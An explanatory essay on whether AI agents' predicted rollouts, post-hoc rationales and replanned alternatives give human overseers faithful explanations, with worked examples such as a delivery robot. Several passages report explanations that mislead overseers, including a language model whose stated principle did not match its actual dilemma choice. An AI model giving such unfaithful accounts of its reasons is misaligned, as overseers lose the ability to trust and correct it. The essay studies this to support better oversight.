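# Can an agent's own action rollouts serve as faithful explanations to human overseers?

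## What a rollout is and what makes an explanation faithful

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings and choosing an action. Such programs control robots, drive cars, play games and carry out tasks on computers. Some agents predict where their actions will lead before they act, and researchers call such a predicted course of events a rollout. A rollout seems to offer a ready-made explanation, because human overseers could look at the future the agent computed and see why it acted. Many other explanations of AI behaviour come from a separate process that runs after the action. A rollout that existed when the agent chose might deserve more trust, but only under certain conditions.

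### Agents, rollouts and plans

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. A *state* is the situation at one moment, an *action* is something the agent can do in it, and a *reward* is a number that scores the immediate result. A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. Designers usually want the agent to look beyond the next reward, so they have it maximise the return, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define as a discounted sum:

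G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Each R is a later reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much distant rewards count. Because the return depends on chance, the agent uses the return's *expected value*, which is its average over the possible futures, weighted by probability.

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry parcels across a building in the shortest expected time. The corridor takes 8 minutes, with a 10% chance of a blockage that adds 20. The lift always takes 9. The expected time by corridor is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 28 = 10 minutes, one minute more than by lift. The robot therefore takes the lift, although the corridor would be faster nine times out of ten.

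To work this out in advance, the robot needs a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes how a typical world model produces a rollout. The software compresses the current observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the numbers for the next moment, and the loop repeats. The resulting sequence of future actions and predicted states is the *rollout*. Oh uses "trajectory" only for what happens in the real environment. A *plan* is the sequence of actions the agent has chosen to carry out. An agent may compute many rollouts, most of them for actions it will never take, and settle on one plan.

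People cannot read the compressed numbers, so an overseer who watches a rollout sees images that a separate component, the decoder, reconstructs from them. Some agents produce no rollout to decode. Oh notes that researchers now also use "world model" for predictive regularities inside a network that has no separate prediction function, and people cannot directly read a rollout from such a network.

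A single rollout also shows only one possible future. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car about to turn left at a junction. Waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change how other drivers respond, what the car can see and how much room it has to recover. The possible futures form a tree, and a rollout is one path through it. The robot's tree has three paths: the lift (9 minutes), the clear corridor (8 minutes) and the blocked corridor (28 minutes).

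### Three things called "the agent's own rollout"

A rollout can mean a simulation that the agent runs while choosing an action. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes such an agent. At every step, it sends an action either to the real environment or to a world model. If it picks the world model, the predicted result is added to the same record as its real observations, and the agent bases its next choice on that record. The prediction can influence the agent's action but isn't guaranteed to. Many agents never run such a simulation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts agents that consult a world model when they choose with agents whose developers use world modelling only as a warm-up in training. The warm-up shortens later computation, but the agent then runs no simulation when it acts, so there is no rollout from the moment of choice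 to inspect.

Other researchers run the simulation after the agent has learned its policy. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) use a transition model (another name for a world model) to predict what the policy would do next and what would follow. If the agent has no such model, they propose training a separate one. The resulting explanation describes the policy's consequences, but the model that predicted them may have played no part in the agent's choice.

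The consequences can also differ from what the agent had learned to expect. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past games. It learned to overestimate the risk of going bust and stopped drawing cards too early. A forward simulation shows how that player's games unfold, but it can miss the overestimated risk that explains why the player stopped early. A simulation run after the decision is more faithful if it repeats the original search with the same model, starting state and random numbers, because it then reproduces the computation that chose the action.

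Recordings of an agent's behavior are also called rollouts. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses as a baseline, runs the agent in a simulator and keeps the clips around important states. A state s is important when a wrong action there would greatly reduce the expected return. Its importance is I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s. These clips are good evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but they contain no forecast by the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) classifies such summaries as explanations of a whole policy, separate from explanations that account for one action by its expected outcome. Only five of the 31 works in the expected-outcome group present the outcome as a sequence, and most show a predicted state or reward instead.

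So for the delivery robot, "its own rollout" could mean the log of the comparison that ended in 9 minutes against 10, a new simulation that an engineer runs the next day, or a video of last month's test drives.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

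Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against using human ratings to measure faithfulness. People could judge whether an explanation matches a model's inner workings only if they already understood the model, so their ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresented how the system worked.

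These worries also apply to agents that plan, even though the explanation is part of the machinery, if we follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Researchers took attention weights, which set how strongly a language model draws on each word, to be a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since each one simplifies, so they ask for a measure of how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or range of situations.

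*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more behavioural standard, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is appealing because prediction is much of what an overseer wants, but an explanation can predict behaviour well without identifying its cause. Suppose the robot takes the lift because the corridor is blocked, which usually happens on weekdays and never at weekends, but its explanation is "it is a weekday". An observer who relies on this explanation will usually predict correctly, but will wrongly expect the robot to take the lift on a weekday when the corridor is clear.

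An explanation should also answer the question the person had in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that why-questions are contrastive. "Why P?" means "why P rather than Q?", where Q, the *foil*, is the alternative the person has in mind. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for either. Contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because the answer needs only the difference between the two cases. Miller also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who disagree that all why-questions are contrastive and hold that people also ask plain ones out of curiosity. An overseer who expected the robot to take the corridor and sees it enter the lift is surely asking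 a contrastive question, and a rollout of the lift journey alone doesn't show how the corridor would have compared.

### Four tests

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits faithfulness into separate requirements for the text that language models write before they answer. A similar split works for rollouts, with two more requirements for an overseer who also wants to know what will happen next.

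*Causal dependence* is about whether changing the rollout changes the action. Barez and colleagues have two requirements here: the steps must matter to the conclusion, and the conclusion must come from the steps rather than from some ulterior motive. An experimenter can test this with an intervention, which means altering one internal part of the system, holding the rest fixed and observing the effect. For example, the experimenter could delete the blockage from the robot's simulation. The corridor would then take 8 minutes and the lift 9, so the robot should switch to the corridor. The edit has to be large enough to make the corridor faster than the lift. If the experimenter only shortens the delay from 20 minutes to 15, the corridor still averages 9.5 minutes, and the robot is right to stay with the lift. Failing to switch counts against the explanation only if the delay is below 10 minutes.

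*Plan adherence* means that the agent then does what the rollout showed, for example that the robot drives to the lift, rides it and delivers the parcel. Agents sometimes have good reason to change their plans, so under the scoring rules in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), if an agent openly revises its plan, the judge compares its later actions with the revised version. The rules also separate adherence from success, since an agent can follow a poor plan exactly. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent that was given plans it had not written. They argue that, conversely, a solved task does not show that the plan led to the solution unless compliance is measured, because the model may have memorised parts of the benchmark.

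*Forecast accuracy* asks whether the world develops as the rollout showed. Errors tend to build up, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, measured this in a platform game, where a world model called STORM got 72.2% of the terrain right at one step and 61.3% eight steps later. When they replaced its internal state with one computed from the real screen, accuracy rose to 96.4% at once and then slid to 70.0% over the same eight steps. (When they write of "faithful" predictions they mean faithful to the environment, which is a different matter from being faithful to the decision.)

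A model can also represent the current state well and still get the effects of actions wrong. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports three training runs of one model on a simulated spinning task. All three captured the current state but predicted the effects of actions less well than an ideal reference. In one run, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

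One ride is enough to check the robot's forecast that the lift takes 9 minutes. Checking the 10% figure would take many corridor trips, and a robot that keeps taking the lift collects no evidence on it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* raises the general problem that a model's ability to accept any action as input does not establish how the world would have responded to an action nobody took.

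An explanation has *coverage* if the part of the computation that the overseer sees contains the reason that decided the choice. Barez and colleagues call the corresponding requirement completeness, under which an explanation must include the causally critical operations but not every internal one. A screen that shows only the robot riding the lift for 9 minutes lacks coverage, because the deciding fact is about the corridor. Adding only the likeliest corridor trip, which takes 8 minutes, would make the choice of the lift look like a mistake.

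Coverage can conflict with what people find satisfying in an explanation. Miller reports that causes satisfy people more than probabilities do, so a designer might drop the 10% and write "the corridor can get blocked". But the robot avoids the corridor because the chance is that high, and at 4% it would take the corridor. Showing everything doesn't solve this, since in Miller's view giving a layperson the full causal chain is not enough to explain the decision.

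An explanation can pass some of these tests and fail others. If the manufacturer had wired the robot always to use the lift, and the screen drew a lift journey just for show, the robot would still enter the lift and arrive after 9 minutes. Adherence and accuracy would be perfect, even though the rollout had no influence on the robot's choice. If the robot did compare the routes but used an old figure for the lift, which has since slowed to 14 minutes, its forecast would be wrong but its explanation would still be faithful, because the wrong forecast produced the choice. Barez and colleagues make a similar allowance for written reasoning, which can be faithful without being correct, since the model may itself reason badly. They also describe models whose written steps may affect the answer but omit a memorised shortcut that also helps produce it, so dependence holds but coverage fails.

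Strictly speaking, only dependence and coverage test whether a rollout is faithful to the decision. Adherence and accuracy affect whether the overseer can use the rollout to predict what comes next.

### Why plausibility is not enough for an overseer

An overseer deciding whether to approve an action, stop it or correct the agent must know what would change the action. Plausible explanations make approval easy even when it isn't warranted. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Bainbridge (1983), who observed that automation leaves people with the monitoring work they do worst, and Green (2022), who argued that human oversight of government algorithms is in practice a rubber stamp. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem, because a convincing explanation serves whoever gives it.

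Faithfulness does not guarantee good oversight either. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied a language model that looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal signal linked to one of its stated reasoning steps changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the step mattered. Three other language models then graded the analyses, given the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. Their combined grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, compared with 53% if every analysis had simply been graded "correct".

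In the robot's case, the useful number is the chance of a blockage, p, below which it switches to the corridor. The two routes tie when 8 + 20p = 9, so that number is 5%. An overseer who knows this can send someone to move the trolleys out of the corridor, or correct the 10% estimate if it is out of date. If the overseer has read only that "lifts are more reliable", they will probably approve the trip without learning of either option. And if the choice of the lift was fixed from the start, clearing the corridor will change nothing, however sensible the explanation sounded.

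## Explanations composed after the action

A *post-hoc rationale* is a reason composed after an action by a program that played no part in choosing the action. Given a floor plan and the fact that the delivery robot took the lift, such a program might produce the explanation "the lift is more reliable at this hour". An overseer has reason to prefer a rollout only if it adds something that a post-hoc rationale lacks. This has become harder to achieve because newer programs of this kind use much more information about the agent than early ones did.

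### Reasons learned from human players

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". They argued that people often don't know why they acted and make up a plausible reason when pressed. They thought listeners still get some insight from these reasons. They tested the idea on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river.

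For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected real commentary from sixty people, who played a version of the game that paused after every move so they could say aloud why they had made it. This produced more than 2,000 moves with reasons attached. The researchers then trained a neural network, of a kind common in machine translation, to generate a reason for a move. Its input is the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left. One of its outputs is "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

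None of that input comes from the agent's decision process. The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the expected return of each possible move, and the network never receives those estimates. Two agents that made the same move on the same board for different reasons would get the same explanation, so the method fails on causal dependence and could achieve coverage only by luck. A sentence that mentions the future could still pass the other two tests, since anyone can watch whether the frog jumps onto the next log and whether the log arrives, although the prediction is really about what a human player would do next.

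The moves that people rated in the 2019 study came from human players, so the explanations could not be checked against an agent's reasons. Most raters had more confidence in explanations from a network that saw the whole board than in explanations from one that saw only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog (48 against 15), and they credited the whole-board network with long-term planning. Yet the researchers had found that a Q-learning agent plays well with only a limited view, so the whole-board network's explanations could mention logs and cars that such an agent never saw. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales need not reveal the true decision process.

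### A simple model fitted to the agent's behaviour

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) record an agent's states and actions and train a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, and here it serves as a *surrogate*, a simpler stand-in for the agent's policy. To explain one action, the software follows the tree's questions for that state and writes them out as text, which a language model turns into an explanation.

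Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble so that a medic can reach victims. They programmed one engineer to clear rubble as soon as it found any ("Rescue") and another to explore every room first ("Search"). In some situations, both engineers make the same next move. In 20 such cases where the agent was following Search, GPT-4 never identified the strategy when given only the task description, with or without examples of the agent's behaviour. It treated any agent in a rescue task as rescuing. Given the tree's questions, it was right in 90% of cases, because the questions were only about unexplored rooms, not rubble.

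The explanations also helped GPT-4 predict the agent's next action in 90% of these ambiguous cases, so a surrogate can forecast behaviour well. But accuracy was only 40% when the Rescue agent was one step from finishing its current task, because the tree's questions were mostly about the present action rather than the one after it.

The tree is not part of the agent, so changing it would change the explanation but not the action. It can include the deciding reason only if it happens to split on the same facts that the agent used, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that it does.

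### Questioning a simulator

A language model can also run experiments before it answers. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, built a system called AXIS that does this for simulated traffic. Suppose a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. The language model receives the question and a text record of the drive, with details such as vehicle positions and labels like "change left". It then picks one of four commands:

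- "remove" deletes a vehicle from the scene.
- "add" inserts a vehicle with a given start and destination.
- "whatif" makes a vehicle carry out a different manoeuvre from a chosen moment.
- "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing at a chosen moment.

When a command changes the scene, the simulator runs the changed scene forward and returns the vehicles' movements and the rewards of the vehicle in question. The language model drafts an explanation and can repeat the cycle up to ten times before writing its final answer.

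In one scenario, vehicle 0 changes lanes after another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn. In simulation, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when AXIS removed the other car, and lost speed when AXIS forced it to stay behind that car. AXIS correctly explained that vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid being held up. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that the other car had moved ahead and created space, which is nearly the reverse of what happened.

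AXIS receives the agent's observed actions and rewards and its responses to altered scenes, but not its deliberation. The simulated vehicles choose their routes with search algorithms that compare possible paths, and the language model never receives that comparison. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, therefore class AXIS as a post-hoc method.

The system's simulations run after the action, so they cannot pass the test of causal dependence. They can show which outside facts made a difference if the simulated vehicle makes decisions the same way as the real one. An overseer could check any forecasts in the explanation, including those about the vehicle's behavior, against what happens. How much the explanation covers depends on whether the language model proposes the right experiment.

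Gyevnár and colleagues evaluated AXIS on ten driving scenarios, with up to three questions about each. Five scenarios involved normal driving, two had a driver behaving irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. Five language models wrote explanations with and without AXIS. (The paper lists o1 in its set-up but o4-mini in its results.) No people took part in the evaluation. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's account and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. Claude also rated how satisfying each explanation was and used it to pick the vehicle's goal and next action from four options.

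| Model | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Preference | Goal prediction | Action prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

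Perceived correctness rose for all five models. The paper reports a smallest gain of 7.7%, while the scores in the table give gains of roughly 7% to 21%. The judge predicted the vehicle's goal more accurately for four of the models, but predicted the vehicle's next action less accurately for three. With no explanation, it predicted the next action correctly 53% of the time, more often than with the AXIS explanations from DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1.

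These gains are probably somewhat inflated. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the draft that the judge rated highest across all the rounds, but a user would receive the last one. The explanations written without AXIS had no rounds, so they couldn't benefit from this selection. The standard errors on the correctness scores, 0.22 to 0.34, are also as large as some of the improvements. The examples from normal driving are still persuasive, because they show the experiments correcting the language model's account.

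AXIS did worse in the other scenarios. The language models seemed to treat every driver as rational, and never tried an experiment with an irrational driver. When vehicles were hidden, the models either missed their influence or treated all other vehicles as hidden.

### Right about the behaviour, wrong about the cause

A surrogate can easily make the "it is a weekday" mistake about the delivery robot. Suppose the corridor is blocked on nine weekdays out of ten and never at weekends. A surrogate trained on the date but not on the state of the corridor would learn that the robot takes the lift on weekdays. This rule would match the robot's choice on 65 days out of 70 (93%), and a language model could turn it into a plausible sentence about busy weekdays. An overseer who believed that sentence would see no point in clearing the corridor, even though only that would change the robot's route.

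General knowledge can hide the same mistake. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to explain a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They scored the explanations by whether a reader could tell which way the program's prediction would move after a change to the input. The language model had no tools for examining the program, yet its explanations scored 78%. When Kim and colleagues retrained the program without its most important input, the number of prior crimes, the score fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The explanations seem to have described what such programs usually do, which happened to be true of the original.

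### The case for explanations that predict

Zhang and colleagues reply that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People predict one another, and their pets, with rough mental models that are wrong about the details. An overseer deciding where a robot may work mostly needs to know how it will behave there, so a post-hoc explanation is faithful enough if it correctly predicts that behavior under changed conditions.

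Much of the evidence for this view comes from *self-explanations*, in which a language model explains its own answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions in areas such as health, business and ethics. Other language models saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the second, with and without its explanation. The study measures how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

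gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried useful information.

It is less clear that this information came from inside the models. The researchers replaced the self-explanations with explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. These produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the self-explanations. The difference, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, was consistent across model families and suggests some self-knowledge. But another model that had seen only the question and the answer could provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

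Although the average results were good, between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though an overseer who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

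Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked each of ten models to make a small edit to a text that would change its own classification, then gave the edited text back to the same model. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. When the instructions told a model to identify the key evidence first, its edits overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked, but they changed its answer less often and so were less faithful explanations. Even a successful edit is limited evidence, since adding an insult to a positive film review may change the classification without showing what made the review positive.

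Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that tests based on changing the input work well for language models. A model may give different answers to the same question on different runs, or react to a missing comma. It may also keep predicting a sentiment after researchers delete every word that expresses one. But randomness seems to be only part of the problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated that inconsistent answers capped the possible gain for the model Qwen3-32B at 77.8%, well above the measured gain of 35.6%.

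Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether explanations are *actionable*, meaning that they help people make better decisions. A doctor could weigh a model's reasons as arguments for and against a diagnosis. This is a good use of a post-hoc rationale when the person can check the arguments independently. It helps less in explaining why an agent acted as it did, because a good argument for taking the lift may have had nothing to do with the robot's choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe, and that actionability complements faithfulness but doesn't replace it.

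Another response is to use a faithfulness test to improve the explanations. *FaithLM* (2026) scores an explanation by giving the model a contrary hint, then repeatedly revises the explanation and the prompt to raise the score. The revisions could exploit weaknesses in the test, so a higher score would be more convincing if a different test confirmed it.

### Checking each claim against the agent

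Kim and colleagues check explanations before users see them. In their method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), a language model drafts an explanation and splits it into claims. One claim might be that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the agent's situation and run the agent's policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. If the action changes as the claim implies, the claim can stay. If the result is unclear, FAX leaves the claim out or marks it as uncertain.

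Researchers tested FAX on three agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game. One agent sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. Agents that had learned different rules sometimes took the same action in the same situation, so general knowledge of the game was not enough to explain their behavior. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions about what the agent would do in an altered situation, and the researchers ran the agent to see which came true.

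FAX's predictions were right 46% of the time, against 20% for the best alternative. A version that only reflected on its draft and rewrote it scored 18%, about the same as the 17% for an unchecked draft. All the methods that used language models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for fluency, so a reader could not have identified the better explanations by their style.

The result is limited because the benchmark grades FAX the same way FAX checks its own claims, by altering situations. The comparison also did not give the other methods an equal number of extra queries to the agent. Kim and colleagues ran no study with human participants, and they warn that users may trust a "verified" explanation too much. Still, the improvement over rewriting alone suggests that testing the agent helps far more than having a language model revise its explanation.

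Repeated tests of the actual policy can reveal a lot about what drives it, even though FAX does not read the agent's internal computation. An engineer who could rerun the delivery robot might find the 5% threshold by lowering the chance of a blockage step by step, without seeing the robot's calculation. But the engineer would first have to think of varying that chance, whereas a record of the robot's original comparison between the two routes would already include it.

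## Explaining a planner's choice by replanning with the alternative

A symbolic planner works out a whole plan before the agent moves, using a model of the world that people wrote as explicit facts and rules. If an overseer wonders why the delivery robot avoids the corridor, the planner can solve the same problem again, this time requiring the robot to use the corridor, and the overseer can compare the two plans. This method doesn't require a surrogate model or a language model's guess.

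### How a symbolic planner works

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) sets out the usual definition of a classical planning problem. A state is a set of facts, such as "the robot is in the mailroom". Each action has a cost, *preconditions* (facts that must hold before the agent can take it) and *effects* (facts that it adds or deletes). The problem also specifies the starting facts and the goal facts. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the goal holds at the end. An *optimal* plan is a valid plan with the lowest total cost.

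Classical planning leaves out probabilities, so suppose the delivery robot knows for certain that trolleys are standing in the corridor, and that it can clear them itself. Its model might look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Main effect | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load parcel | robot and parcel in mailroom | robot has parcel | 1 |
| Drive to lift | robot in mailroom | robot at lift | 3 |
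| Ride lift | robot at lift | robot on the lab's floor | 4 |
| Drive to lab | robot on the lab's floor | robot at lab | 2 |
| Clear trolleys | robot in mailroom | corridor clear | 4 |
| Drive along corridor | robot in mailroom, corridor clear | robot at lab | 8 |
| Hand over parcel | robot at lab with parcel | parcel delivered | 2 |

The goal is "parcel delivered". The fastest plan is to load the parcel, take the three lift actions and hand the parcel over, which takes 1 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 minutes.

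To find this plan, a simple planner keeps a list of unfinished plans and always extends the one that takes the least time so far. When it reaches "parcel delivered" at 12 minutes, the corridor plan is already at 13 minutes (load, clear, drive) and the parcel is still undelivered, so the search stops without completing that plan. Practical planners usually also use a *heuristic*, a rough estimate of how far each state is from the goal, to choose which state to explore next. Many of them return a valid plan without establishing that it is the fastest.

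### From a question to a second plan

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, argued that planners are well placed to explain themselves because the model is separate from the algorithm. It describes what the agent can do, not how the planner should choose, so people can understand it without knowing how the planner works. They listed six questions that a planner should be able to answer:

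- Why did you do that?
- Why didn't you do something else?
- Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine?
- Why can't you do that?
- Why do you need to replan now?
- Why don't you need to replan now?

They proposed that the planner try out the user's alternative. They rejected simply retelling the algorithm's steps in plain language, since heuristic values mean little to most users. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is no better, because the user knew that already.

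Fox and colleagues give an example in which two rovers collect a rock sample, a soil sample and an image. The original plan takes 53 time units, and Rover0 samples the rock. To explain why Rover1 didn't sample it, the researchers removed Rover0's sampling action and ran the planner again. In the new plan Rover1 did everything, which took 63 units. That shows the alternative is slower, but a user might still wonder why Rover0 was now idle. When the researchers forced the planner to use Rover0 somewhere, it added a pointless drive. When they required Rover0 to achieve one of the goals without sampling the rock, the planner found no plan. The underlying reason was in the problem description. Rover0 could not reach the soil site, and only Rover1 had a suitable camera, so sampling the rock was the only useful job for Rover0. It took several rounds of questions to get close to this reason, which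 did not appear in any of the new plans.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turned this idea into a general method:

1. The user asks a contrastive question about the plan, such as "Why doesn't the robot drive along the corridor?"
2. The software turns the question into a constraint, here that the plan must include "drive along corridor".
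3. It compiles the constraint into the planning problem. It invents a new fact, "has driven along corridor", makes this an effect of the action and adds it to the goal.
4. The same planner solves the altered problem.
5. A separate program checks that the new plan is also valid in the original model.
6. The screen shows the two plans and their costs side by side, with colours for actions that are new, missing or at a different time.

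The user can then ask about the new plan, and that question adds another constraint. The constraint is added to the problem, so the planner doesn't need to change. Researchers have also built contrastive methods for learned policies, but those agents often have no written problem to add a constraint to and solve again.

For the delivery robot, the new plan is to load the parcel (1 minute), clear the trolleys (4), drive along the corridor (8) and hand the parcel over (2), which takes 15 minutes in total. Loading and handing over take the same time in both plans. The corridor drive is 1 minute shorter than the three lift actions, which take 9, but clearing the trolleys adds 4. The extra 3 minutes therefore come entirely from the trolleys. An overseer could have someone else move them, and the corridor plan would then take 11 minutes, compared with 12 for the lift plan.

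### Which questions it handles, and how well

Krarup and colleagues showed plans from three settings to 15 participants to find out what people ask about them. The participants asked 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions. Of the 168, 151 (90%) fitted one of seven contrastive types that the method can handle. The most common of these were why an action was in the plan (75), why the plan used one action rather than another (35), and why an action was missing (17). The other 24 were about order and timing. These results fit Miller's view that why-questions are contrastive, at least for people who already know the model.

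A constraint can match the wording of a user's question but miss what the user meant. In one example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry deliver two pallets in 20.0 minutes. If a user asks why Tom didn't pick up the second pallet, the planner produces a sensible alternative that takes 23.5 minutes. If the user asks why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, the new plan has Tom set up the shelf for no reason and then continue much as before. Krarup and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter constraint requiring the action to contribute to the goal. The planner satisfied it with a 29.0-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. A person who suggested using shelf 4 probably had neither plan in mind, so they learn little about their idea from the extra time.

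The method is fast enough for a conversation. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 benchmark problems. For every problem, the median question added less than 4 seconds to the planning time, although the planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 questions. They also combined up to twelve questions on each of 30 problems, and the planner still solved 20 of the problems with all twelve constraints.

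There is less evidence that people benefit. Twenty volunteers used the system to understand the warehouse plan. All of them saw the new plans beside the original, but only half also saw the differences highlighted and the plans' costs. That half gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others. Satisfaction is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, and the study did not test whether participants could predict or correct the planner. Several participants wanted more than a comparison, and one asked for an explanation "showing the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

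Later work has extended the approach. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) describes an algorithm that compares two robot plans and narrates only the differences, which shortens the explanation. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a contrastive tool for hybrid problems, in which some quantities change continuously while the agent makes discrete choices.

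### Justifying a plan and reporting a search

The 15-minute plan shows that the lift was a better choice than the corridor, but not that the planner compared 12 minutes with 15 when it chose. In the simple search described above, the planner computed the second figure only after the overseer asked. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations cannot directly answer questions about the planning process. In a follow-up to their 2017 paper, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction between explaining *how* an algorithm reached a decision, which mainly helps experts find faults, and explaining *why* the decision makes sense given the information the agent has.

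If the planner always finds an optimal plan, the difference matters little to an overseer. Any optimal planner given this model would take the lift, whatever order it searched in, and would switch to the corridor if the trolleys disappeared. The trolleys are therefore a real cause of the choice, and the comparison passes the test of causal dependence through the model, even though the second plan came later.

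Without that guarantee, the result of replanning needs more careful reading:

- If the new plan costs more, the original beats the version of the alternative that the planner found. A better version may exist.
- If the costs are equal, the model gives no reason to prefer either plan, and the choice came down to how the search ran.
- If the new plan costs less, the planner missed a better option the first time.
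- If the planner finds no new plan, the alternative may be impossible, or the planner may have run out of time.

Krarup and colleagues found that the planner often missed better plans in their harder problems, even though they chose their questions at random rather than targeting weak points. In a problem about stacking crates, the original plan had a duration of 256, and forcing one different action into it cut the duration by about 85, or a third. Telling a user that the planner chose the original because it was better would be false. The comparison reveals the better plan, so an overseer can use it to audit the original as well as to understand it.

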